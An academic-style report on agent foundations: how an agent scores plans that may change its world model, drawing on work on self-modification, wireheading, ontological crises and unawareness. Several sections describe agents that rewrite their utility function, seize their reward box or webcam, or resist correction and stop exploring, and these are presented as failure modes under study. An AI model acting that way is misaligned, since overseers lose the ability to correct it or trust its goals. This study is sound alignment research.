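# Scoring plans whose outcomes the agent's current world model cannot represent

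## How an agent scores a plan with its current world model

An agent plans by predicting what each course of action would lead to and rating the predictions against a goal. The predictions and the goal must describe the world in the same terms. This causes a problem when a plan would teach the agent something. An agent that learns enough may come to describe the world in new terms, and some of the futures its plan leads to may make sense only in those terms, but it has to rate the plan in its current ones. Versions of this problem are studied by economists who work on unawareness (how people decide when they have not thought of every possibility), philosophers of decision, and researchers in agent foundations (a branch of AI safety research that studies idealised agents mathematically). Most of them start from the same standard account of how to score a plan.

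### Expected utility

A *world model* is the representation an agent uses to predict the results of its actions. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) defines the term exactly for simple settings. The environment has a set of states, and a transition function gives the probability of moving from one state to another when the agent takes a certain action. A world model is any approximation of that function whose errors stay within a known bound. The *ontology* of a world model is the set of states, objects and features it uses to describe things. A goal is usually expressed mathematically as a *utility function*, which assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes.

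With these in hand, the score of a plan $p$ is

$$\text{score}(p) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid p)\, U(o)$$

Here $o$ runs over the outcomes in the world model, $P(o \mid p)$ is the probability the model gives to outcome $o$ if the agent follows plan $p$, and $U(o)$ is the utility of that outcome. This sum is the plan's *expected utility*, and the agent picks the plan with the largest one. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), rate whole agents in the same way, using utilities for entire histories of states and probabilities over the environments an agent might face. Their utility function belongs to the designer, and the agent need not contain a copy. The agents in this report do contain a utility function and use it to score plans themselves.

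*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) describes a toy world in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. Its reward is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks there. Suppose one plan is certain to bring in one diamond, and a riskier plan has a 60% chance of bringing in three diamonds and a 40% chance of bringing in one rock. The safe plan scores 1 and the risky plan scores 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 1 = 1.4, so the agent chooses the risky plan. To score each outcome, it needs only the number of rocks and the number of diamonds in the goal area.

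Could a designer avoid the whole issue by building an agent with no world model? Probably not, if the agent is to be good at much. Richens and colleagues prove that an observer can recover a world model from the behaviour of any agent that is competent at a wide enough range of multi-step goals. Let $n$ be the number of sub-goals the agent can handle in sequence and $\delta$ its failure rate relative to the best possible agent. For a transition with true probability $P$, the error in the recovered value is at most

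$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

This comes to 0.1 for a transition that happens half the time and an agent that matches the best possible one on goals 51 sub-goals deep. The theorem assumes a finite environment that the agent observes fully, and it does not cover agents that aim only at the next state. It shows that the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions) encodes a model, but not that the agent uses that model to score plans.

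### Which goal should judge the future

The formula becomes ambiguous once an agent can change itself, because $U$ could stand for the agent's current goal or for a different goal it may have later.

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) describes a chess-playing agent that sends its moves through a text interface. A bug in the interface lets the agent submit a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns the maximum value, 1. If the agent scores futures with the utility function it will have by then, no chess move can score higher than this command. If it scores them with its current utility function, the command scores badly, because an agent that values every position equally will lose games. Designers therefore want an agent to score plans with its current utility function, since one that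 uses its later utility function gains by swapping a hard goal for an easy one.

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro had argued informally in 2008 that intelligent systems would tend to protect their goals, since a goal is likelier to come about if the agent's future versions still pursue it. Everitt and colleagues formalised the argument and looked for the places where it breaks. In their model, each action has an effect on the world and also selects the policy or the utility function the agent will have at the next step. They compare three value functions, meaning three ways of computing how good an action is:

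| Value function | Utility function that judges the future | Policy assumed for later actions | Effect on self-modification | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Future | Either | Encourages it | An agent that cares only about surviving |
| Ignorant | Current | Current | Indifferent | Accidental self-damage |
| Realistic | Current | Future | Discourages it | Resistance to correction |

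The realistic version gives an action $a$, taken after history $h$, the value

$$Q(ha) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,u_{\text{now}}(hae) + \gamma V^{\pi'}(hae)\,\right]$$

where $e$ is what the agent perceives next, $\gamma$ is a discount between 0 and 1 on later utility, and $\pi'$ is the policy the action installs. $V^{\pi'}$ is the value of carrying on under that policy, still by the present utility function. Put the present policy in place of $\pi'$ and the result is the ignorant value function. The hedonistic one swaps $u_{\text{now}}$ for the utility function the agent will have next.

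A hedonistic agent does best by permanently setting its utility to 1. Its total utility is then $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 10 when $\gamma$ is 0.9, which is the maximum for any policy. An ignorant agent sees no difference between two actions that do the same thing in the world but install different policies, so it may install a disastrous one. The theorem for realistic agents states that if the first policy is optimal, every policy the agent later adopts chooses actions that are just as good by the original utility function. The proof is by induction. If a new policy would act badly after some possible percept, installing it has a lower expected value than keeping the old policy, because the agent gives every percept a positive probability. An optimal agent would therefore not install it.

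Everitt and colleagues conclude that the option to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent foresees the consequences and judges them by its current utility function. They admit that part of this is "nearly tautological", since a realistic agent maximises the quantity they use to measure performance. However, the theorem does rule out harm from unlucky tie-breaking. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, had proved a similar result only for agents that require a strict improvement before changing themselves.

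Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, show that the 2016 theorem does not hold for agents with limited rationality, whose performance may deteriorate exponentially once they can modify themselves. An inaccurate model of the environment is one of the four imperfections they study. A survey, *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), accordingly lists the theorem among results that hold only under assumptions about rationality and the preservation of utility.

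Even perfectly realistic agents resist designers who want to correct a mistaken goal. They also have a reason to stop exploring, because exploration usually lowers expected utility as the agent currently calculates it. This is a concern for a theory of plans that lead to learning, because an agent that stops exploring may never find out that its world model is wrong.

### Showing the future to the present goal

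Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, reach the same design by starting from the problem of reward. They begin with AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of an agent that maximises reward across all computable environments. AIXI's programmers reward it by pressing a button when they like what it does. A capable enough agent will work out that it can get more reward by controlling the button than by pleasing the programmers, a failure known as wireheading. The programmers might move the button inside the agent, as a sealed box that issues rewards and punishes tampering, but the agent would still gain by getting control of the box.

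The agent loses its incentive to rig the box when it scores each plan by feeding the predicted future to the box as it is today, instead of predicting what the box will output later. A plan to rig the box leads to a future with a rigged box and no useful work done, and today's box gives that future a low score. Demski and Garrabrant credit the idea to Daniel Dewey, who in 2011 called such agents observation-utility maximizers. The argument still holds if the box represents uncertainty about the true goal.

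Demski's essay *Stable Pointers to Value II* (2018) calls the failure that this design prevents the "easy problem of wireheading". The hard problem, specifying the goal, remains. If the goal is whatever people want, the agent could score well by giving everyone a drug that makes them want only the drug. A *stable pointer to value* would refer indirectly to what people value without giving the agent a reason to tamper with it. Nobody has a general method for constructing one. Scoring plans relies on a more modest and fairly secure procedure, in which the agent predicts a plan's outcome with its current model and judges that outcome by its current goal.

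### When the goal is a concept in a learned model

Everitt and colleagues assign utilities to histories of actions and percepts, but most goals people care about concern the things that cause the percepts. Hibbard gives the example of his dogs, which are out of sight. He believes they are resting in the kitchen and judges them to be reasonably happy. He bases this judgment on his model of the dogs because he can't currently observe them.

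Hibbard builds agents that do likewise. The agent first finds the program $q_0$ that best explains its history $h$ of actions and observations, weighing how well each program fits against how long it is. It then computes utility from the internal states of that program:

$$u(h) = \sum_{z} P(z \mid h, q_0)\, u_{q_0}(h, z)$$

where $z$ is a possible history of the program's internal states. This is the expected-utility sum again, except that the outcomes are now states of something the agent has learned. Hibbard's purpose was to stop agents from deluding themselves by tampering with their own sensors. An agent of this kind loses by tampering, because it can no longer estimate the hidden states its utility depends on. In one of his two worked examples the agent expects 0.875 utility per step if it keeps watching the world and 0.5 if it blinds itself. He offers these as examples and does not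 prove the point for a broad class of agents.

This design requires the designer to write down the goal before the agent has learned the model that the goal refers to. So the goal begins as a specification, such as a name, a description or a set of images, which the agent later matches to some structure in its model. In Hibbard's other example, the world has three on-off variables, and the agent's sensors show two of them. The goal is to make an action match "the environment variable that is not observed". The two visible variables repeat a seven-step sequence, but they have only four possible configurations, so the agent infers a third variable and ties the goal to it.

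The specification works because exactly one variable in the world fits it. If no variable fit, or several did, the specification would fail to identify one. Hibbard accepts that the agent would then either fail or keep learning in case it finds a match. He thinks a designer with no prior knowledge of the environment cannot write a model-based goal. He is more hopeful about the physical world, where designers know roughly what exists and can write "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise" with some confidence that the agent will identify both John Smith and his health.

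John Wentworth's essay *The Pointers Problem* (2020) is less optimistic. Its main example is a person who wants ghosts to actually be happy, not just to believe that they are. If there are no ghosts, nothing in the world determines whether this person has got what they want. Wentworth argues that human values take as inputs the *latent variables* of a world model, which are the things a mind infers without observing them directly, and these need not correspond to anything outside the mind.

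An agent can also learn its goal from examples. Demski's essay describes an agent that sees examples of people building bridges and doing other things, and fits a classifier to the states of its own world model. When the model changes, the agent refits the classifier to the same examples. The weakness is that "what people labelled as bridge-building" fits the examples at least as well as bridge-building does, and the agent cannot use any further labelled example to tell the two apart.

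### The assumption that every future has a description

All these designs assume that the agent can already describe every future worth scoring. The sum in the formula runs over outcomes in the current model, so a future missing from the model adds nothing to the score. Everitt and colleagues build this assumption into their mathematics by drawing actions and percepts from fixed, finite sets and having every utility function assign a value to every history. The assumption is less secure for Hibbard's agents, because their utilities depend on a learned program that further learning may replace. He remarks that an agent cannot use its current model to evaluate a more accurate prediction model in advance, and can learn the better model only from its history.

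The assumption is very hard to satisfy for an agent that is part of the world it models. Demski and Garrabrant point out that such an agent is smaller than its environment, so the true universe is not among the hypotheses it can consider. Wentworth gives a simpler example of a premodern thinker whose world model might not have been able to represent the idea of genetic engineering, however carefully someone asked for an opinion on it.

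An agent faces an *ontological crisis* when its goal is not well defined in the ontology it now accepts. De Blanc (2011) observed in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* that the agent must work out what the goal means in the new ontology before it can plan again.

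## What it means for a future to lie beyond a model's concepts

An agent can fail to foresee an outcome in several ways, and only some of them leave it unable to score that outcome against its goal. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, the philosophers Steele and Stefánsson describe a tenant who has heard that the rent may go up and is wondering whether to buy a flat instead. The tenant wants to make ends meet. The tenant can rent or buy, and the landlord can raise the rent or not, so the tenant's model contains four outcomes.

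### Unlikely, coarse, missing and dissolved

Suppose the tenant gives a rent rise a 1% chance. The model still includes a rent rise and assigns it a utility, so the outcome adds a little to the score of each option. If the rent does go up, the tenant only has to change some probabilities.

Now the tenant hears that the central bank may raise interest rates, which would make a mortgage more expensive. "Buy, and the rent goes up" splits into two outcomes, one with higher interest and one without. This is *refinement*, awareness growth that divides a known possibility into finer ones. The old description was true but too coarse, because it lumped together futures that differ in whether the tenant can pay the bills. Every description leaves something out, usually harmlessly, and is too coarse only relative to a goal. In another of Steele and Stefánsson's examples, someone choosing between cycling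 and driving to work can ignore whether a neighbour eats breakfast before nine.

The tenant may also realise that the landlord could sell the flat. None of the four outcomes covers this, since a flat that is no longer for rent has neither a higher rent nor the same one. This is *expansion*, awareness growth that adds a possibility no known description covered. Steele and Stefánsson distinguish it from refinement by the length of a possibility, which is the number of basic propositions true in it. In pure expansion, the agent gains possibilities but none gets longer. "Rent, and the flat is sold" is no longer than "rent, and the rent is higher". In refinement, at least some possibilities get longer, as "buy, and the rent is higher" does when the tenant adds "and interest is higher". Adding the sale increases the tenant's outcomes from four to six, and adding the interest rate, which matters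 only to a buyer, increases them to nine.

The tenant presumably knew all along that landlords sell flats. Steele and Stefánsson define unawareness broadly, to include anything an agent could not factor into the decision without more evidence or reflection, so it covers forgetfulness as well as missing concepts. They also give historical examples. When Iceland built its first hydropower plant in 1904, the effect of burning coal on the climate played no part in the decision, and before the late nineteenth century nobody could have taken electrons into account in any decision. For plans that lead to learning, the cases with missing concepts are the important ones, because a planner can often fix forgetfulness by thinking for longer.

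In the remaining case, the concept that the goal uses has no definition in the agent's new model. De Blanc imagines an agent that knows classical physics and aims to keep a region at a particular temperature, which it understands in terms of how atoms move. It then adopts a quantum model, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all. The outcome can be as ordinary as a warm room, and the agent may predict every thermometer reading correctly. Physicists did define temperature in quantum terms, but they had to work out what the new definition should preserve, and de Blanc's agent has no rule for doing that.

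Expansion and dissolution look alike before the agent learns anything, since in both cases the current model lacks the outcome or its important features. They differ in whether the agent can score the outcome once it learns the facts. The tenant can easily see how bad the sale would be after thinking of it, because "making ends meet" still means what it always did, but an agent whose concept has dissolved still can't score the outcome.

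### Comparing a model with its successor

Agent foundations has a formalism that makes these distinctions sharper. It treats a model as a triple

$$M = \{F, E, Q\}$$

where $F$ is a set of features, such as pressure or momentum, and $E$ is the set of environments the model is good for, each one a combination of feature values. $Q$ gives conditional probabilities $Q(E_1 \mid E_2)$, where $E_1$ and $E_2$ are subsets of $E$. In words, if some facts hold, $Q$ gives the probability of certain others. The definition is loose enough to fit Newtonian mechanics, causal graphs and Bayesian models, and it does not require a complete list of possible worlds.

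Let $M^* = \{F^*, E^*, Q^*\}$ be a successor model. It improves on $M$ if two conditions hold. There must be a map $q$ from some part $E^*_0$ of the new environments onto the old ones, so that every old environment corresponds to at least one new one. And the new model's predictions, translated back into old terms by

$$Q^*_0(E_1 \mid E_2) = Q^*\big(q^{-1}(E_1) \mid q^{-1}(E_2)\big),$$

must be at least as good as those of $Q$, by whatever standard of accuracy or simplicity is in use. The formalism calls any such $M^*$ a refinement of $M$. This is a wider use of the word than Steele and Stefánsson's, because the new model may also contain environments that the old one lacked.

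In an example using gases, the old model has four features: pressure $P$, volume $V$, temperature $T$ and amount of substance $n$. It makes predictions using the ideal gas law, $PV = nRT$, where $R$ is a constant. Its environments are those near standard temperature and pressure, where all gases roughly obey this law. The successor model adds a fifth feature, the volume taken up by a mole of the gas's own molecules, which differs from gas to gas. This feature allows the model to use the more accurate van der Waals equation. The old environment "one litre of gas at standard temperature and pressure" now corresponds to several new ones: one litre of nitrogen, one litre of oxygen, and so on. The map $q$ drops the fifth feature and sends all of these back to the single old environment.

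The successor model also covers environments in which the two laws clearly disagree. These lie outside $E^*_0$, where $q$ does not apply, so they have no image in the old model. An agent whose goal $R$ is defined on the old model can score a new environment $e^*$ inside $E^*_0$ as $R(q(e^*))$, but it cannot score environments outside $E^*_0$ this way.

An unlikely outcome is a member of $E$ with a low probability under $Q$. An outcome described too coarsely is one that $q$ reaches from several new environments. An expansion adds environments that have no image, but lacking an image is a weaker condition than lacking the concepts to describe an outcome. For example, a strongly compressed gas has no image in the old model, but it still has a pressure. An agent whose goal is to keep the pressure low can still apply that goal, even though its old law predicts the pressure badly. A goal becomes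 hard to apply when no feature in $F^*$ can replace the feature it used to depend on, or when several can and they disagree (splintering).

Dissolution fits this picture only partly. Where the quantum world behaves much like the classical one, the agent can still use $q$ to get answers. For example, it can call a room warm because the room's classical image is warm. The agent has trouble in environments with no classical image, and a plan that leads to new physics and then to new technology would presumably lead to many such environments.

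### Is expansion really a separate kind?

Giving the agent a *catch-all* from the start turns every expansion into a refinement. A catch-all is a placeholder for every possibility the agent cannot describe, read as "none of the above". The tenant's model would include "other ways the landlord affects my living arrangement", and learning about the sale would split this into "the flat is sold" and whatever is left.

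Steele and Stefánsson reject the catch-all as a general model. They argue that to understand "every other way the world might be", an agent would have to grasp the full set of possibilities and subtract the ones it knows, but it doesn't grasp the full set. They also want their theory to cover agents that have no idea they are missing anything, and a catch-all would misdescribe how such agents think.

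For agents that expect their awareness to grow, Steele and Stefánsson use a *subjective catch-all*, which stands for a broad class of possibilities the agent suspects it has left out but isn't meant to cover everything. Their example is solar radiation management, a proposal to cool the planet by putting reflective particles into the stratosphere, which nobody has tried on anything like the necessary scale. A policy-maker might prefer going ahead under every contingency they can name and still decide against it because of what might happen under the contingencies they can't. Steele and Stefánsson accept that growth in awareness is then formally a refinement, even if the policy-maker thinks of it as an expansion. On their account, awareness genuinely expands only for agents that did not allow for such growth.

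De Canson (2024), in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, argues that ordinary Bayesianism never needed expansion. In the paper's example, a person with a wrapped book wonders whether it is a novel or a collection of poems, and has never heard of short stories. The person might come to consider whether the book is a hardback or a paperback, or whether the poems are in verse or prose. Everyone agrees that both are refinements, but they disagree about the case in which the person comes to consider short stories.

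A Bayesian agent's set of propositions is closed under negation and "or", so if it contains "novel" and "poems", it must also contain "neither a novel nor poems". This catch-all is there even if the agent never learns anything more. When the agent hears about short stories, the catch-all splits into "short stories" and "something else", while "novel" and "poems" stay as they were. De Canson calls this the *refinement view*, on which all awareness growth is an increase in the ability to tell possibilities apart.

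De Canson argues that people can often assign a sensible probability to a catch-all, despite the usual objection that nobody can do this for a proposition whose content they don't know. If the book comes from a friend who loves experimental literature, "neither a novel nor poems" may be the easiest of the three options to judge. A physicist who knows how many past theories have failed has good reason to think the right one has not been formulated yet. Many ordinary propositions are just as opaque to the people who consider them. For example, someone with no training in physics can wonder whether supersymmetry is true without knowing what it says.

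In Steele and Stefánsson's model, an agent that knows of only two film genres, comedy and thriller, has no other possibilities to consider, so it must be certain that any film is one or the other. De Canson's later paper, *On Algebra Relativisation*, objects that the agent should then be willing to bet its life on this, which is absurd. Failing to think of a third genre is different from believing that there isn't one. De Canson allows that an agent's possibilities may depend on its point of view, but holds that they should depend on what it takes to be possible rather than on what it can put into words.

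De Canson's argument about probability seems stronger. An agent that gives zero probability to everything it can't name will be badly overconfident, most of all about plans that lead to unfamiliar situations.

The dispute has limited bearing on scoring plans, however, because a catch-all gives the agent a place to put the missing probability but doesn't supply the utility that the expected-utility formula also needs. De Canson's evidence is about how likely the unknown is. A physicist may infer from the record of failed theories that the true theory is still to come, but can infer almost nothing from it about whether the world that theory describes is a good one. With hindsight, one can redescribe any discovery as ordinary learning within a large enough space of possibilities, but this doesn't help the agent, which lacked the relevant feature when it made its plan.

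Neither side has much of an account of what happens when a new model drops an old concept. On the refinement view, every old proposition is equivalent to some combination of new ones. But if atoms have no sharp boundaries in a new quantum model, there may be no exact set of quantum possibilities that corresponds to "The atoms in this region are moving at such and such a speed." Steele and Stefánsson let an agent add basic propositions but not remove them. They mention that rational learning can involve dropping a concept, as when a believer in homeopathy learns that it has no physical effect and stops counting it as an alternative treatment, but they leave such cases for future work.

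### An agent that starts with every hypothesis

The most serious objection to this problem is that an agent would never face it if it started with a rich enough set of hypotheses, because it could then represent every outcome of its plans.

AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, is the standard example. Its hypotheses include every computer program that takes in the agent's actions and outputs predicted observations and rewards. They therefore include a program that predicts the results of quantum experiments from the start, when the agent has seen only everyday events such as falling apples. To move from classical to quantum physics, the agent only has to shift weight from some programs to others.

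There is a reassuring theorem about mixtures of this kind. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, considers a predictor that averages over hypotheses $\mu_i$ with starting weights $w(i)$, and measures its errors by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. On any sequence of data, however long, its total loss exceeds that of hypothesis $i$ by at most

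$$-\log w(i).$$

If the quantum program starts with a weight of $2^{-100}$, the agent's early ignorance of quantum physics adds at most 100 bits to its lifetime prediction loss.

The goal can be equally stable. De Blanc notes that an agent avoids ontological crises if its utility function depends only on its percepts, because the set of possible percept sequences stays the same even when everything else in the ontology changes. AIXI is one such agent, since it values only its reward.

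Some AI safety researchers make a more general form of the objection. They argue that an agent with a fixed prior, and a utility function written in the terms of that prior, can never abandon its ontology. When it receives strange data, it either becomes more and more confused or, if its prior is expressive enough, models the data in the terms it already has. Its utility function still applies in both cases. This seems right, and it means that an undefined score is a problem only for agents that replace their ontology. But the researchers add that the utility function may no longer correspond to reality in the way its designers intended.

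### What remains of the problem for such an agent

De Blanc considers percepts the wrong thing to value because an agent that values them has a reason to wirehead. The article *ontology identification* gives the example of an agent meant to turn as much matter as possible into diamond. If its utility depends on what its webcam shows, it will make the webcam show pictures of diamonds.

AIXI also handles a change of physics like any other update. Every observation shifts weight between programs, and nothing in the algorithm marks the shift at which the world turns out to consist of different things. If its designers wanted it to slow down or ask for help at that point, they would have no signal to trigger this.

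The obvious fix is to define utility on what the programs represent, as Hibbard's agents do. For AIXI this means finding the diamonds inside an arbitrary program that predicts well, and *ontology identification* argues that there is no general way to do this. The program might contain a detailed simulation of atoms in a format nobody can recognise. In the article's most extreme example, the program simulates a different universe in which a superintelligent civilisation evolves and predicts AIXI's observations. To count the diamonds, the utility function would have to find that civilisation and decode its thoughts, which would work only if the civilisation had kept count.

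Suppose the designers restrict the hypotheses to universes made of classical atoms, all in one known format. Carbon is object type 6, and the amount of diamond is the number of type-6 objects bound to exactly four other type-6 objects. The utility function is now clear and always defined. Then the agent runs some quantum experiments. It has no quantum hypotheses, so its simplest explanation is that it lives in a universe of classical atoms containing a gigantic computer, which simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the agent's webcam. The agent then tries to increase the amount of diamond in the universe outside the computer. It is not obvious what it would do, but there is little reason to expect our universe to end up with many diamonds.

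Here the utility function still assigns scores, but they no longer serve its purpose. The article adds that giving zero probability to universes made of quarks leads to the same behaviour as believing in them but not caring what happens there. An agent with a fixed ontology now has a well-defined score of the wrong thing instead of an undefined score. This may well be worse, since an undefined score at least gives the agent a reason to stop.

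Even AIXI has to assign some values by convention. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, extend it to a wide class of utility functions over histories. Some of AIXI's hypotheses predict a certain number of steps and then nothing, and no algorithm can filter these out. One can interpret the missing predictions as the agent's death or as complete ignorance about what comes next.

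The choice can reverse the agent's preferences. In one of their examples, action 1 always pays 1, while action 2 pays 2 but has a 50% chance of ending the interaction before it pays. A reward at step $t$ counts for $2^{-t}$. Always taking action 1 is worth 1. An agent that always takes action 2 is still collecting rewards at step $t$ with probability $2^{-t}$, so if the end means death and no further reward, this policy is worth

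$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} 2 \cdot 2^{-t} \cdot 2^{-t} = \tfrac{2}{3}$$

and action 1 is better. Under the reading as ignorance, Wyeth and Hutter have the agent assume the worst continuation consistent with what it knows. The only possible rewards are 1 and 2, so the worst case is a reward of 1 at every remaining step. That adds another 2/3, for a total of 4/3, and now action 2 is better. They admit that ignorance does not in itself justify this kind of pessimism.

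Finally, nobody can run AIXI. Sterkenburg presents a short proof, which goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, that no computable predictor succeeds on every computable sequence. For any computable predictor, we can build a sequence by choosing, at each step, a next bit to which the predictor assigns a probability of no more than 50%. The sequence is computable because the predictor is, and the predictor never learns it. A predictor that averages over a set of hypotheses converges on any sequence that one of those hypotheses describes, so if the predictor works this way, no hypothesis in its set describes this sequence.

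Ray Solomonoff and Leonid Levin tried to avoid this obstacle by allowing a wider class of hypotheses, which a computer can only approximate from below. The resulting predictions are still not computable. A computer can produce estimates that eventually settle on the right values, but it has to stop and act on its current estimate. If it stops by a computable rule, the method is no longer universal. Sterkenburg concludes that "there can be no universal prediction method".

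Any agent we can build will start with some hypotheses missing. When it needs one of them to explain its observations, reweighting the hypotheses it already has won't be enough. It has to add the missing one, and its utility function may not assign a value to the states that the new hypothesis describes.

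## Why the score is undefined or arbitrary for plans that bring about learning

Take an agent that must choose between a familiar plan and one that would teach it something important. To fix the scale, let the worst outcome it knows be worth 0 and the best be worth 1. The familiar plan, K, leads for certain to an outcome worth 0.60. Plan L has a 70% chance of leading to known outcomes worth 0.80 and a 30% chance of leading to an *unrepresentable outcome*. The agent could describe this outcome with its *successor model*, meaning the world model it will have after the learning, but not with its current one, at least in the respects that matter to its goal. If $u$ is the value of that outcome, then

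$$\text{score}(K) = 0.60, \qquad \text{score}(L) = 0.7 \times 0.80 + 0.3u = 0.56 + 0.3u$$

L scores higher than K if $u$ is greater than 0.04/0.3, or about 0.133. This is a low threshold on a scale from 0 to 1, but the agent has no value for $u$. The example also makes the problem easier by assuming the agent knows that L has a 30% chance of leading to an outcome it can't describe.

The argument that agents will face choices like this has four premises:

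1. The agent scores plans by its current goal.
2. That goal gives values only to outcomes in the agent's current ontology.
3. Some plans lead to learning that changes the ontology.
4. Some outcomes of those plans matter to the goal in ways that only the successor model can describe.

If all four are true, the expected utility of such a plan includes an undefined term. The agent either leaves the plan unscored or fills the gap with a default based on convention rather than the goal.

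### How well the premises hold up

Designers have good reason to make an agent judge the future by its current goal. Everitt, Filan and colleagues showed that an agent that uses its future goal instead gains by swapping a hard goal for an easy one. It is hard for the agent to keep its current goal and take only its future knowledge to fill in $u$ when that knowledge comes in new concepts, because the agent must decide what its goal means in those concepts before it can use the knowledge.

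Some goals cover more than the agent's current ontology. A goal about percepts still applies after any change of ontology, though it gives the agent a reason to wirehead. De Blanc mentions another exception, in which the programmer states the goal in one ontology and a procedure translates it into all the others before anyone turns the agent on, so the agent starts with a complete utility function. This requires the programmer to specify in advance every ontology the agent might adopt, perhaps as a family of models with adjustable parameters. Any agent we can build will lack some hypotheses, so it could still come to adopt an ontology outside that family.

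Goals that an agent learns for itself have a similar limit, as the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes explains in *My AGI Threat Model* (2021). He considers a reinforcement learning agent whose designers write a reward function, which might give rewards for correct answers to maths problems. From these rewards the agent learns a value function, which it uses to judge plans. The reward function's input might be a camera feed, but the value function's inputs are the latent variables of the agent's world model, so it can only rate things for which the agent has a concept. In the same way, you need a concept of football to like football. If you have never conceived of some pattern, you can't like or dislike it, even if you would find it rewarding on coming across it. Byrnes concludes that you can't and won't plan to bring it about.

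A reader replied that deliberation can expand what an agent can value. For example, someone who has never heard of football but has played another sport can imagine a new game and form an opinion of it. The reader wasn't sure how many basic concepts an agent would need for this, or whether that question has a definite answer. In another discussion, Byrnes accepts that people build new ideas from pieces of old ones, but says the value function will then rate a new idea more or less by the values of its pieces, and the result may not be what people would have wanted.

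The reply seems right, and it means that an agent can represent many outcomes it has never considered. The agent should therefore think for a while before it decides that it has no value for $u$. But deliberation can only work with the pieces the agent already has. If none of them corresponds to what makes an outcome good or bad, the agent will construct a rough stand-in for the outcome and score that instead.

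Byrnes's conclusion is only that an agent can't aim at an outcome it can't conceive of. The agent can still reach such an outcome while aiming at something else. For example, an agent that chooses L may want only the known outcomes worth 0.80.

Most learning doesn't change the learner's ontology. Byrnes's later essay *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025) gives the example of hearing that the capital of Uganda is Kampala, which updates your world model but leaves your desires as they were. Education, however, can change an ontology. The philosopher L. A. Paul and the economist John Quiggin argue in *Transformative Education* that a successful university education amounts to a conceptual revolution in one person. They say that learning to think critically leads students to replace some of their concepts and discover new intellectual frameworks, and that a deep enough change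 alters who they are. A school-leaver deciding whether to enrol is therefore considering a plan like L.

Ordinary scientific progress can have the same effect on a machine. The diamond-making agent in Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* starts out treating carbon atoms as basic. If it then discovers nuclear physics, it will no longer treat them as basic.

Byrnes thinks that a capable AI system would have to keep updating its world model after deployment, because otherwise it couldn't learn an idea in a conversation and go on using it indefinitely. It would also have to keep updating its value function to learn when the new idea is worth applying. Another researcher disagreed in the comments and expected massive training before deployment to be enough, since a system trained on enough variety learns how to learn. They disagree mainly about the mechanism, and on either view the system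 can acquire ideas it didn't have when it made its plan.

### Whether the missing part matters

The last premise, that the outcome matters in ways the current model can't describe, needs the most care. An agent can have trouble valuing even an outcome it can describe. *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory I* (2014) discusses someone deciding whether to eat Vegemite for the first time. This person can describe the outcome but doesn't know what Vegemite tastes like, and so can't tell how much utility to give it. Becoming a parent may be a larger case of this problem. These examples show that a missing utility is a familiar problem, but they are milder than plan L. The Vegemite eater can at least list the possibilities, from delicious to disgusting, and knows that taste is what matters.

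Conversely, an agent can miss a possibility without losing anything. *The value of information and the value of awareness* (Quiggin, 2013) works this out for a decision-maker who faces two equally likely states of the world and is aware of only one. For example, suppose a farmer has thought about dry seasons but not wet ones. Preparing entirely for one kind of season earns 2 if that season comes and nothing otherwise. The unaware farmer prepares for a dry season and earns 1 on average.

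Suppose first that the farmer has to divide a fixed effort between the two seasons, so that the two incomes always add up to 2. A farmer who knows about wet seasons can earn 1 in each, which is no better on average than what an unaware farmer earns, so awareness is worth nothing. A forecast is worth 1, because it lets the farmer prepare for the right season and earn 2 every time. Now suppose that the same effort can prepare for both seasons. Then awareness is worth 1, because the aware farmer earns 2 whatever the weather, and the forecast is worth nothing. The two values always add up to 1 in this example, and Quiggin proves that for a wide class of choice problems their sum doesn't depend on how easily the decision-maker can prepare for several states at once.

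The cost of a blind spot therefore depends on the agent's options. Only someone who already knows about wet seasons can do the calculation, so the unaware farmer can't use it to find out whether the blind spot is costly. Quiggin also measures every outcome in money, which means the farmer would know what a wet season is worth on hearing of it. The agent considering plan L may not know what a new outcome is worth even after hearing of it.

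The premise is most convincing for research and invention. In a footnote to the 2025 essay, Byrnes points out that you can't decide whether a new technology is good or bad without an opinion about a future where people already use it, and the natural concepts for describing that future may differ from today's. He uses this to criticize researchers who hope to give an AI system goals made of concepts that fit the present world well.

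### Running the defaults

An agent that can't score L must still act. If its program drops plans without a score, it chooses K, which amounts to treating $u$ as lower than any number. Otherwise it needs a default, and there are at least three simple ones.

The simplest value to assign the unknown outcome is zero. An agent may use zero even if nobody chose it, because leaving the outcome out of the sum has the same effect. L then scores 0.56, and the agent chooses K.

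The agent could instead ignore the unknown outcome and *renormalise*, which means dividing the remaining probabilities by their total so that they add up to 1 again. L then scores 0.80 and wins. The traders in an example that Quiggin takes from Heifetz, Meier and Schipper reason somewhat like this. Each of the two is unaware of something that might affect the value of an asset, and disregards the states in which it does. Renormalising gives the same score as assuming that the unknown outcome is worth 0.80, the average of the plan's known outcomes. The probability of the unknown outcome also has no effect on the score, so L would still score 0.80 if it had a 99% chance of leading to something the agent couldn't describe.

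The remaining option is to treat the unknown outcome as the known state it most resembles. If that state is worth 0.5, L scores 0.56 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.71 and wins. But the result depends on how the agent measures resemblance. A different measure might pick a state worth 0.1, and L would then score 0.59 and lose.

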